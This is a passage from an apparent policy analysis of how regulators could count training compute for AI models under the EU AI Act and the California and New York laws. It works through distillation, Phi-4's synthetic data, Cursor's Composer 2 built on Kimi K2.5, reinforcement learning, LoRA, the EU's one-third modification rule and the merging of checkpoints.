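Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to deal with distilled models. One is to regulate every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, even if the developer never releases the teacher. The other is to lower the threshold for students by the amount of compute that distillation saves. They estimate this saving at up to tenfold, which would lower the EU threshold to 10^24.

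Both proposals would cover Maverick. But the tenfold figure comes largely from students that were about ten times smaller than their teachers, and a smaller student doesn't always match its teacher. If the saving is 60%, as in the cited experiment, the adjusted threshold would be 4 × 10^24, and Maverick's own 2.2 × 10^24 would fall below it.

Regulating every student of a large teacher would avoid estimating the saving, but it would also cover some very weak models. A student with 1 billion parameters that learned from Behemoth on 100 billion tokens would use only 6 × 10^20 FLOP for its own training. New York's original clause dealt with this by covering only students that had capabilities similar to their teacher's and met a minimum cost.

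Counting the teacher's forward passes seems a better general rule for students that learn from probabilities. The small student's total would rise to about 5.8 × 10^22, far below the EU threshold, while Maverick's would rise above it. The count grows with the amount of text the teacher helped the student learn from, and the developer needs to know only the teacher's active parameters and the number of tokens. The rule works badly for students like the smaller R1 models, which can learn a lot from a few billion tokens of worked answers. For those, a capability test is likely to be more informative than any count of the distillation compute.

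## Phi-4: counting the compute behind synthetic data

A developer can also train a model on text that another model wrote, instead of on a teacher's probabilities. In the R1 example, the generated text came to a few billion tokens and took almost no compute to produce. Microsoft used hundreds of billions of generated tokens for Phi-4, a small language model from December 2024. At that scale, generating the text can take more compute than training the model on it.

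Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) state in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that the model has 14 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, pre-training took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twelfth of the EU threshold of 10^25. The hardware figures are roughly consistent with this. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a review of language models, says training took 21 days on 1,920 H100s. Those chips could have done 3.4 × 10^24 operations in that time at their 16-bit peak, so the estimate implies a utilisation of about 24%.

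Generated text made up 40% of Phi-4's training tokens, and model-written versions of web pages another 15%. Each group had about 290 billion unique tokens. Microsoft ran the generated text through the model almost 14 times and the rewritten pages about five times. Every repetition adds to the training compute, but the developer only has to generate the text once.

The two groups add up to 580 billion tokens, but Abdin and colleagues say elsewhere that all their synthetic datasets total about 400 billion. They don't explain the difference, and the lower figure may leave out some of the rewritten pages. The calculations below use 400 billion. With 580 billion, every generation figure would be 45% higher.

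### How Microsoft made the text

The team started from excerpts of web pages, books and code. Models turned these into exercises, discussions and worked solutions, often over several rounds in which a model criticised a draft and rewrote it.

The team also discarded material at several points. It generated several answers to each question it had collected from websites, and dropped the question if all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or unclear). For some programming data, a model wrote instructions to fit existing code and then wrote new code from those instructions. The team kept the pair only if the new code closely matched the original. It also tested the generated code.

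Calculating the compute behind the synthetic data requires knowing the size of the models that wrote it and the share of their text that Microsoft kept. Microsoft doesn't seem to have published either. Abdin and colleagues call OpenAI's GPT-4o Phi-4's teacher, but that doesn't show how much of the text GPT-4o wrote.

### A hypothetical total for generation

Generating text takes only forward passes, so:

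generation compute ≈ 2 × generator's active parameters × (tokens kept ÷ share kept)

The table shows how the total compute for Phi-4 would depend on the share of samples that Microsoft kept, if the generator had 200 billion active parameters. That number is illustrative, not an estimate of GPT-4o's size.

| Samples kept | Generation, FLOP | Generation plus Phi-4's own training, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
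| All | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 in 2 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |

If Microsoft kept one sample in ten, generating the data took about twice as much compute as training the model. If it kept about one in 58, the combined compute would cross the EU threshold, although the finished dataset would be no larger.

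The true figure is probably nearer the top of the table. Epoch AI estimates that generating Phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, or 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, and calls even that a relatively extreme case. For 400 billion tokens, this estimate is consistent with a generator that has about 260 billion active parameters if no samples were discarded, or only 26 billion if nine in ten were. Epoch AI doesn't show its calculation, so we can't tell what generator size and discard rate it assumed.

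The formula also leaves out the text that the generator reads. A model has to process a page before rewriting it, and reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. If the original and the new version are equally long, this doubles the compute. A separate model that reads and grades every sample would add more. The Commission's guidelines mention only passes "used to generate the data", but grading should probably count too, since it improves the training text and isn't purely diagnostic.

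### The case for counting it

The European Commission's rule for private synthetic data counts the compute used to generate discarded samples. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100, because it needed all of them to find those 10. If one in ten of Phi-4's samples was kept, its cumulative total under this rule is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Under Erben and colleagues' proposed two-question test, the total is 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP regardless of the share kept, because other developers could reuse the text.

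The Commission was following recital 111 of the AI Act, but there is also good evidence that generated text can make a model more capable. In one experiment, Microsoft trained two models on the same number of tokens. The first was trained on its synthetic data 12 times, while the second was trained on the same data 4 times and on fresh web pages for the remaining tokens. The first scored higher on a broad test of knowledge.

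*It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company Pleias and several universities, reports a more direct comparison. The researchers trained three models with the same design and about 600 million parameters, one on SYNTH, a dataset that AI models wrote from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles, and the other two on ordinary Wikipedia pages and on educational PDF files. With nearly equal training compute, the SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests, even after the researchers gave the other two extra training in answering questions. The three models would appear equal to a regulator who looked only at the training runs.

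Synthetic data doesn't help with everything. Microsoft trained a 13-billion-parameter test model on synthetic data alone, and it scored 12 points higher than the previous Phi model on programming but almost 15 points lower on trivia questions.

### The case for leaving it out

Erben and colleagues argue that it is hard to audit a dataset for synthetic text, and even harder to guess which model wrote it. They also point out that a dataset remains useful after the training run, even for entirely different models, so they regard generating it as closer to collecting data than to training. They mention UltraFeedback, a public dataset that contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

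Their other objection is that discard rates vary. The same training example could be the best of 10 attempts or the best of 100, so there is no fixed amount of compute per example. This is a serious problem for an outsider who has only the finished dataset, but a much smaller one for the developer, who can record how many tokens it generates. The objection therefore seems stronger against verifying the count than against requiring one.

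Discard rates cause another problem, though, because a developer with badly written prompts will throw away more text and report more compute than a careful developer who ends up with equally good data. Some of the compute in the lower rows of the table could therefore be waste, in which case a higher total would not indicate a more capable model.

The Commission's exemption for failed experiments also makes it unclear what counts as a discarded sample. Suppose a developer tries ten different prompts, generates a batch of text with each, and keeps only the best batch. It could call the other nine failed experiments, which it may leave out of the count. If it had mixed the ten batches and picked out the same text, the rest would be discarded samples, which count. In the one-in-ten example, the choice of label would change the total by 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all ten batches seems more consistent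 with the Commission's reasoning, because the developer needed the other nine to know which was best.

### Publishing the data

Developers may leave out the compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Suppose a model's own training used 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and generating its private synthetic data took another 1.6 × 10^24. The total is 1.06 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. If the developer puts the dataset online, the total falls to 9.0 × 10^24, and the model no longer meets the threshold even though its parameters haven't changed.

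The Commission made the exemption because public synthetic data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This makes sense for a developer who downloads web pages without knowing which ones a model wrote, but not for the company that generated the data and knows where they came from.

The guidelines don't specify when the data must become public or what happens if the developer publishes only the samples it kept. The rule on discarded samples applies when a model trains on data that are not publicly accessible, so by publishing the kept samples, the developer could argue that the discarded nine-tenths are exempt too.

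Publishing the text lets competitors train on it, which probably makes the loophole unattractive to most companies, except those just above the threshold. The exemption also does some good, because outsiders can inspect a public dataset and smaller developers can use it. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from the data company DatologyAI, describes one public synthetic dataset with 1.5 trillion tokens, several times as many as Microsoft generated for Phi-4.

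The six-month rule Casper and colleagues suggest would make this loophole harder to use, because a developer's own recent releases would still count. A simpler rule would be to count the compute behind any text the developer generated or commissioned for the model, even if it later publishes the text. The developer already has the records, and someone who only downloads the dataset would still count none of that compute.

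### Buying the data

Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts unless the data are public, even if the developer bought them. Buying a dataset therefore shouldn't lower the correct total, but it could easily lower the reported one, because the buyer may not know what size model generated the text or how much of it the seller discarded. Erben and colleagues note that the hardware method can't measure compute on machines the developer has no access to.

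Erben and colleagues' approach has the advantage of avoiding this problem, because it excludes all reusable synthetic data. Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from the price, which would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a price also covers staff and profit.

Much of the compute count for Trinity Large, an open-weight model from 2026, could depend on the data seller's records. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arcee AI and its partners trained the model on 17 trillion tokens. It has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, so the rule of six gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DatologyAI prepared all the pre-training data and generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code.

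Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. If that mix included the 8 trillion synthetic tokens once, about 40% of the training data was synthetic. The table shows the compute needed to generate those 8 trillion tokens under two assumptions about the generator's size.

| Generator's active parameters | All samples kept | 1 in 10 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
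| 200 billion | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The lowest figure is 4% of the model's own training compute, and the highest is more than three times the EU threshold. The top row is more realistic. DatologyAI's method for web text builds on the one in *BeyondWeb*, where a rewriting model with 8 billion parameters produced only slightly better training data than one with 3 billion. A small model is often enough to rewrite web text because the source already contains the facts. Phi-4's exercises and worked solutions required the generator to supply more of the content itself.

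Rewriting takes little compute, which also limits what counting it can achieve. In DatologyAI's tests, a model with 8 billion parameters needed only 23 billion tokens of the improved data to match the accuracy it reached on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text. By the rule of six, this saved 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP of training. Writing 23 billion tokens with a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth as much. Some of the saving came from choosing better pages to rewrite, and DatologyAI sells this service, so the result may overstate the benefit. Even so, counting every rewriting pass would only slightly raise the total a regulator sees for a model trained much more efficiently.

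### Dividing the compute among several models

Developers often train more than one model on a dataset they have generated. The European Commission doesn't say whether each model's total should include all of the compute used to generate the dataset or only a share.

By the SYNTH project's measurements, producing the final dataset took 6,145 H100 GPU-hours, while training the 600-million-parameter model took 843. The researchers trained four models on the data and assigned each a quarter of the generation compute, or 1,536 GPU-hours. *It's All Training* notes that each model's share shrinks as more models are trained on the data.

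Other ways of dividing the same hours give very different results. The table compares the 600-million-parameter model with the smallest of the four, which has 56 million parameters and took about 176 hours to train. The last two rows use the published token counts and the rule of six.

| Way of dividing | Smallest model, GPU-hours | 600-million-parameter model, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| All of it to each model | 6,145 | 6,145 |
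| Equal shares | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| By number of training tokens | 1,880 | 1,660 |
| By training compute | 280 | 2,620 |

To convert these hours to operations, the researchers assume 20% utilisation, which gives 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP for the dataset. But generating all of the nearly 80 billion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model, the size of their main generator, would take about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 9%. Processing the source articles probably explains part of the gap. Chips also tend to have lower utilisation when generating text than when training, so a developer that applied its training utilisation to generation hours could overstate the total.

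Dividing the compute makes sense for working out what a project cost, because the shares add up to the real total, but it works badly for a threshold. In the earlier example, a developer that used 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data could train three tiny extra models on the same text and reduce the main model's share to 4 × 10^23. Without any change to the main model, its total would fall from 1.06 × 10^25 to 9.4 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

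It seems better to include all of the generation compute in each model's total, because a model learns just as much from a dataset when other models use it too. The same operations would then count towards several models, but this is only a problem if someone adds the totals together. The Commission's wording also supports this approach, since it covers the passes used to generate the data and doesn't mention dividing them between models.

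The drawback is that a very small model could have a very large total. The smallest SYNTH model's total would include 35 times as many hours for generation as for its own training. A developer could reduce this distortion by counting only the generation compute for the part of the dataset each model used, including the samples discarded in making that part. The largest SYNTH model trained on about 50 billion of the nearly 80 billion tokens, so its total would include a little over 60% of the generation compute. Under the EU guidelines, none of the generation compute would count toward any of the four models, because the researchers have published the dataset.

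## Composer 2: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on another company's model

Microsoft trained Phi-4 on text that other models had written. A developer can also take another company's finished model and train it further. The new model contains the results of both companies' training, and its total could include the compute used by one company or both.

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI coding tool, released Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying that it had built the model from another company's. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer known as Fynn discovered this by routing the tool's traffic through a debugging server. The model's internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, so the discovery seems to have depended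 on an oversight. Cursor soon confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Moonshot did not object, and described "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model as Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Cursor continued pre-training the model on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

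### What "a quarter of the compute" could mean

The base model's compute depends on how much text Moonshot used. Digital Applied (2026), a guide on a marketing company's blog, gives 15.5 trillion tokens for the training of Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot developed K2.5. The calculation here assumes another 15 trillion for K2.5:

6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP

If the base model's compute is a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor contributed 1.8 × 10^25. The base model's compute is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the finished model's is more than twice the threshold. Even if Moonshot used only the 15.5 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the threshold.

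The bigger uncertainty is what Robinson meant by compute. VentureBeat refers to the "total compute used to build Composer 2", and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) refers to the compute behind the final model. The Decoder writes that a quarter of the "pretraining" came from the base, which is hard to believe because Cursor would have had to continue pre-training on about 92 trillion tokens, three times as many as Moonshot used.

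None of the three reports gives a unit. If Robinson meant FLOP, Cursor did a very large amount of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning takes about 8 operations per active parameter per token, because the model first writes the text and then learns from it. At that rate, 1.8 × 10^25 operations would cover about 69 trillion tokens, or 1.4 billion attempts at a task if each ran to 50,000 tokens. DeepSeek used about 5 million attempts to train R1-Zero. Cursor's actual number of attempts would be lower than 1.4 billion, because some of the compute went to continued pre-training and attention adds operations per token in long attempts. Even so, it seems at least as likely that Robinson meant chip-hours or money, which companies track anyway.

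The table shows how much this matters. The assumptions about speed and price are only illustrations.

| Meaning of "a quarter" | Assumption | Cursor's training, FLOP | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | None | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | Cursor's chips did twice as many useful operations an hour as Moonshot's | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | Cursor's chips did a fifth as many, because generating text is slow | 3.5 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
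| Money | Cursor paid twice as much per operation | 8.8 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The number of operations per hour could be higher or lower. Cursor did the continued pre-training in 8-bit arithmetic on B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, which would raise it, but reinforcement learning tends to lower it.

### Rollouts, scores and updates

For Composer 2, each round of reinforcement learning went roughly like this:

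1. Cursor's software picked a programming task, and the model attempted it several times. Each attempt, or rollout, was a series of actions such as searching the code, editing a file or running a command.
2. The software scored each rollout on whether the code was correct and concise and followed good engineering practice.
3. The training software adjusted the parameters to make the actions in the better rollouts more likely.

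Generating a rollout takes 2 operations per active parameter for each token, and training on it takes the usual 6. The total of 8 comes to about 2.6 × 10^11 operations per token for Composer 2, not counting attention. The files and command results that the model reads during a task also count as tokens.

Many developers also run a frozen copy of the model on each rollout to keep the new version from drifting too far from the old one. This adds 2 operations per parameter, and a scoring model of the same size adds another 2, for a total of 12. The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train scoring models, but does not mention the compute used to run them. As with a teacher's forward passes, the general rule suggests that running them counts.

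That exclusion may leave out a lot of compute. Epoch AI points out that a company might generate millions of answers to build a scoring model, and that OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The rollouts clearly count under the two-question test that Erben and colleagues propose, because they depend on the model's current state. Cursor updated the model's parameters in the middle of a rollout, so later tokens could come from a newer version than earlier ones.

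Rollouts that teach the model nothing are harder to classify. Cursor compared the rollouts for each task with one another, so if they all received the same score, the scores gave no basis for preferring any of them. For models below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, the test is whether compute contributes directly to a parameter update, and the compute for these rollouts arguably doesn't. It should still count towards the cumulative total, because the Commission includes discarded samples of private synthetic data and a developer can't know in advance which tasks will be uninformative.

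Composer 2 also ran ordinary programs during its rollouts, such as tests of the code it had written. California's threshold includes integer operations, so a strict reader might count their operations too. Ten minutes on eight processor cores, at an assumed 10 billion operations a second each, would add only 4.8 × 10^13 operations, about 0.4% of what a 50,000-token rollout takes.

Cursor gave the model several attempts at each task and checked whether any succeeded. Both the average score and the best score rose during reinforcement learning, so the model seems to have learned to solve new problems as well as becoming more likely to choose solutions it could already find. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly has the second effect, which would weaken the case for counting it as heavily as pre-training. Cursor's result supports counting the compute, although the company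 was testing its own product.

### AlphaGo Zero and Tülu

Generating a rollout takes a third as many operations as training on it, as long as the developer trains on everything the model generates. But in the Go program AlphaGo Zero, searching for each move took about 540 times as much compute as training on it. If training took the usual equivalent of three forward passes, the program ran its network about 1,600 times to choose each move, then trained on that move once.

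A language-model developer could do something similar by generating many rollouts and training only on the best. If it generated 100 rollouts for each one it kept, generation would take 33 times as much compute as learning, so counting only the parameter updates would leave out 97% of the total.

By contrast, training Tülu 405B to favour the better answers took only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating the text for this training would have taken only 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, even if models as large as Tülu had written ten times as much as AllenAI used.

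Tülu's average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues call this a marginal improvement, but warn that similar methods can greatly improve particular abilities that matter for safety.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, usually takes more compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that it took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, or about 1% of the compute used in pre-training. They guessed the number of examples per training step from the batches Meta used in pre-training, so the true amount could be quite different.

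### How much reinforcement learning R1 needed

DeepSeek's R1 became the standard example of a model that used a large share of its compute after pre-training. Erben and colleagues put that share at about 20% of the total budget, citing an outside estimate. Epoch AI puts the reinforcement learning compute for R1-Zero at a fifth of what was used to pre-train its base model. The two estimates differ slightly, since 20% of the total would be 25% of the pre-training compute.

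A count of the rollouts suggests a much smaller number. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question. That makes 5.3 million rollouts. R1-Zero started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters. If the average rollout had 10,000 tokens, which is an assumption, then:

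8 × 37 billion × 5.3 million × 10,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Including attention raises this to about 2.1 × 10^22, or 0.6% of the base model's pre-training compute. To reach a fifth of that pre-training compute, the rollouts would have had to average about 100,000 tokens each, close to the length of the longest texts on which DeepSeek trained the base model.

The estimates of a fifth may refer to chip time or cost rather than operations. Chips have low utilisation when they generate text, so reinforcement learning takes a larger share of chip time than of operations. But low utilisation alone would have to account for a factor of 35, so the estimates were probably also based on more or longer rollouts than DeepSeek used. If the smaller figure is right, counting R1's reinforcement learning towards DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from R1, would hardly change V3's total.

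Epoch AI reports that R1-Zero's score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A regulator who looked only at the change in total compute would have had little reason to re-examine the model.

### Training with most parameters frozen

A modifier doesn't have to adjust all of a model's parameters. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones alongside them. For each grid of parameters W, the model uses

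W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are two narrow grids that together contain far fewer numbers than W, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest version adds only about 3 million.

The saving in compute is much smaller than those numbers suggest. The forward pass still uses every frozen parameter, at 2 operations each. The backward pass carries the error back through every layer to reach the new parameters, which takes another 2. The software skips only the calculation of how each frozen parameter should change. Training therefore takes about 4 operations per frozen parameter per token instead of 6, which matches the 67% that Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives for LoRA's compute relative to full fine-tuning.

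In reinforcement learning, LoRA cuts the total compute by only a quarter, from 8 operations to 6, because it doesn't reduce the compute needed to generate rollouts. A developer who applied the rule of six to the 3 million new parameters alone would understate the compute for learning by a factor of about 1,800.

Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even in its smallest version. This is probably because a rollout's score provides very little information, perhaps one bit for thousands of tokens, so a few million parameters can store what the model learns. LoRA did worse with very large datasets, as in pre-training. The experiments used fairly small models, and Cursor adjusted all of Composer 2's parameters. But if the result holds for larger models, two modifiers could make equally capable models and correctly report compute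 totals for their own training that differ by a quarter.

### The EU's one-third rule

Most companies that fine-tune a model don't take on any duties for it under the EU AI Act. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

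The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, for example, takes ten times as many operations as training one with 10 billion parameters on the same number of tokens. A fixed limit would have been stricter for people who modify large models.

A company that modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the modification, so the company doesn't have to describe how the base model was trained.

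Some modifiers can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took. The Commission gives them fixed limits instead:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original model has systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, if it doesn't

These are a third of the thresholds for the two categories. Since a model normally has to exceed a category's threshold to be in it, the fixed limit is almost always lower than a third of the original model's actual training compute. For a base with Kimi K2.5's estimated compute, the ordinary limit is about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the fixed one is about 60 times lower. A modifier therefore has a good reason to ask for the original figure or estimate it, but the original developer has no similar reason to provide it.

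If a model has systemic risk and modifying it takes more than a third as much compute as its original training did, the Commission presumes that the new model has systemic risk too. The modifier then has to notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for models with systemic risk, because the original developer couldn't have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

The fraction also depends on the two definitions of training compute in paragraph 118. The two invented models from the discussion of that paragraph each used 6 × 10^24 FLOP for direct training, but their cumulative totals were 9.9 × 10^24 and 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit for modifying the first is 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the limit for the second is 3.4 × 10^24. A company that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify one of them would become the provider of the modified version if it started from the first model, but not if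 it started from the second.

The choice between LoRA and full tuning could matter in the same way. Suppose a company's reinforcement learning on Kimi K2.5 would take 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP with full tuning, which is more than a third of the base model's training compute. With LoRA and the same rollouts, it would take about 1.65 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a third.

A more serious objection is that a third seems far too high a threshold for reinforcement learning. If another company had trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek's base model, the added compute would have stayed below a third even on the 25% estimate, despite the jump from 10% to 71%. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it "primarily forward-looking". One proposal, from another study in the same collection as Erben and colleagues', is to classify modified models by changes in their behaviour.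 That would be a better way to catch a model like R1-Zero, though a developer couldn't apply it before training.

### Composer 2 under the rule

Composer 2 is one of those few cases. A third of the base model's estimated compute is 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor's own compute is about nine times that. The result would hold in every row of the earlier table. Cursor's compute would be below a third of the base's only if the base accounted for more than 75% of the total, instead of a quarter.

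The systemic-risk rule for modifiers doesn't apply, because Kimi K2.5's estimated total is below 10^25 FLOP. But Cursor also has to check its finished model against the ordinary systemic-risk threshold. When a developer starts from existing parameters, the Commission counts the compute that went into them toward the new model's cumulative total. On the FLOP reading, Composer 2's total is 2.3 × 10^25, so it presumably has systemic risk even though its base model did not.

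This second result is less certain. Cursor needed to add only 4.1 × 10^24 operations to reach the threshold, so the answer would hold unless Robinson's statement overstated Cursor's share of the operations by more than a factor of four. In the table, the row with slow text generation falls just below 10^25. An outsider can't rule that row out, but Cursor could settle the matter from its own records. A developer that notifies the Commission has to give its estimate to two significant figures and describe its method.

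Cursor could also argue that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, though the argument seems weak. Sanger told Bloomberg that it "won't help you do your taxes" and can't write poems, according to The Decoder, and the Commission exempts models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech. But the Commission counts code as text, and Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web. Its base was a general model, and training on code probably didn't remove most of that model's knowledge. Testing Composer 2 would be a better way to decide than reading its training history.

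Who modified the model might also matter. Moonshot said in its statement that Cursor used a reinforcement-learning platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI. When someone tunes a model through another company's service, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters. Cursor chose the data and the training method and sells the result, so it is probably the modifier, but the question would be harder if the hosting company kept the parameters to itself.

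### A chain of modifiers

The one-third rule is less clear when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose the original model took 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and three companies in turn each add 30% to the total training compute of the model they receive. The table is in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| Company | Compute added | Running total | Added, as a share of the model received | Added, as a share of the first model |
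|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | 6.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Modifier A | 1.8 | 7.8 | 30% | 30% |
| Modifier B | 2.3 | 10.1 | 30% | 39% |
| Modifier C | 3.0 | 13.2 | 30% | 51% |

Under the guidelines, each company's running total includes the compute used to produce the parameters it starts from, so Modifier B's model crosses the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

They don't settle whether Modifier B has any duties. The test compares the modification with "the original model", and the Commission doesn't say which model that is when someone has already modified the first one. If it is the model B received, B added only 30% and isn't a provider, and neither are A and C. The chain would then produce two models above the threshold, and no modifier would be responsible for them.

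If the original model is the first one in the chain, B and C both exceed the one-third threshold and become providers. This reading seems better because the Commission defines modifiers as companies "distinct from the original provider". A never became a provider, so the only provider before B is the company that trained the first model.

But that reading also leaves a gap. If three modifiers each add 1.8, or 30% of the first model, the total goes from 6.0 to 7.8, 9.6 and then 11.4. The last model is above the threshold, though no single modification exceeded a third. If the Commission noticed the model, it could still step in, because the fraction is only a guide to whether a significant change has occurred, and the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds.

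The guidelines also don't specify whether one company's successive modifications to a model should be counted together. A company that added 30% to a model's training compute, released the model, and then added 30% to the new total would have added 69% overall. When a provider keeps developing its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, which suggests adding the stages together. The Commission doesn't extend this treatment to a company that modifies a model but isn't yet a provider.

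A simple solution would be to add up all the compute used since the last company that counted as a provider. Modifier B would then compare 4.1 with 6.0, which is clearly more than a third. But B would need to know how much compute A had used, and A, which has no duties, would not have to tell B. Each company could instead publish a running total with the parameters.

### California's wording

California's law, like New York's, covers the first training run and any later material modifications that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. It has no one-third rule. Composer 2 is far below both states' threshold of 10^26 however this wording is read, but the interpretation would matter for larger models.

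Neither law specifies who must have done the first training run. If another company's run counts, a university that slightly fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have made its own frontier model. The American laws' revenue test would spare the university the heaviest duties, but it could still face the lighter ones. It would have no duties under the EU's rule.

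If only the developer's own operations count, a company could take a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, add 9 × 10^25 of its own, and stay below the threshold even though the model's total is 1.8 × 10^26. Including the base model's operations seems closer to the law's wording, which lists the first run and later modifications as parts of one quantity. California could then add a minimum size for modifications, as the EU has done, to avoid covering people who barely change a model.

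### How much compute now comes after pre-training

Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. It estimated that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o. But it also wrote that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

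Cursor's disclosures from 2026 appear to fit that forecast. Robinson put Cursor's own training at three-quarters of the compute for Composer 2, and the company put it at 85% for Composer 2.5, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* traces the 85% to a chart that Cursor published after the launch. This time Cursor openly named the base model, which was again Kimi K2.5, so the two percentages can be compared. If both percentages refer to FLOP, Cursor's own training rose from 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model's total rose from 2.3 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25.

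These figures are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. A company that starts from someone else's base model uses no compute on the first stage, so all of its compute can go to later training. Cursor's share also includes continued pre-training, the same kind of training Moonshot did, and the percentages don't separate it from reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Composer 2.5 followed the recipe for Composer 2, but lists its additional training data as undisclosed. Without the number of tokens in each stage, an outsider can't tell whether reinforcement learning made up most of Cursor's compute or only a small part.

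Cursor says on its Composer 2.5 page that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. This next model will therefore have no base model from another company to count. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5 and the percentages refer to FLOP, training it would take about 3.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times the threshold in California and New York.

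## Command A and Llama 3: models made by merging checkpoints

Cursor started from one existing model and kept training it. A developer can also merge several trained models by combining their parameters into a single set. Merging needs almost no compute, so a merged model's total compute depends on how much of the earlier training the developer counts.

### Averaging parameters

The usual method is a weighted average. Each parameter of the merged model is

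merged value = w₁ × value in model 1 + w₂ × value in model 2 + …

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1. If a parameter is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 in three models, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, its merged value is 0.33. The models need the same design so that their parameters match up one to one. The merged model is the same size as each of the originals.

Averaging six models with 111 billion parameters each takes 11 operations per parameter, or about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP, which is less than it takes to train one of those models on two tokens.

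Developers merge models for two main reasons, according to *WSM* (2025), a paper on pre-training. One is to smooth out a single training run by averaging several of its checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during the run. The other is to combine the abilities of separately trained models.

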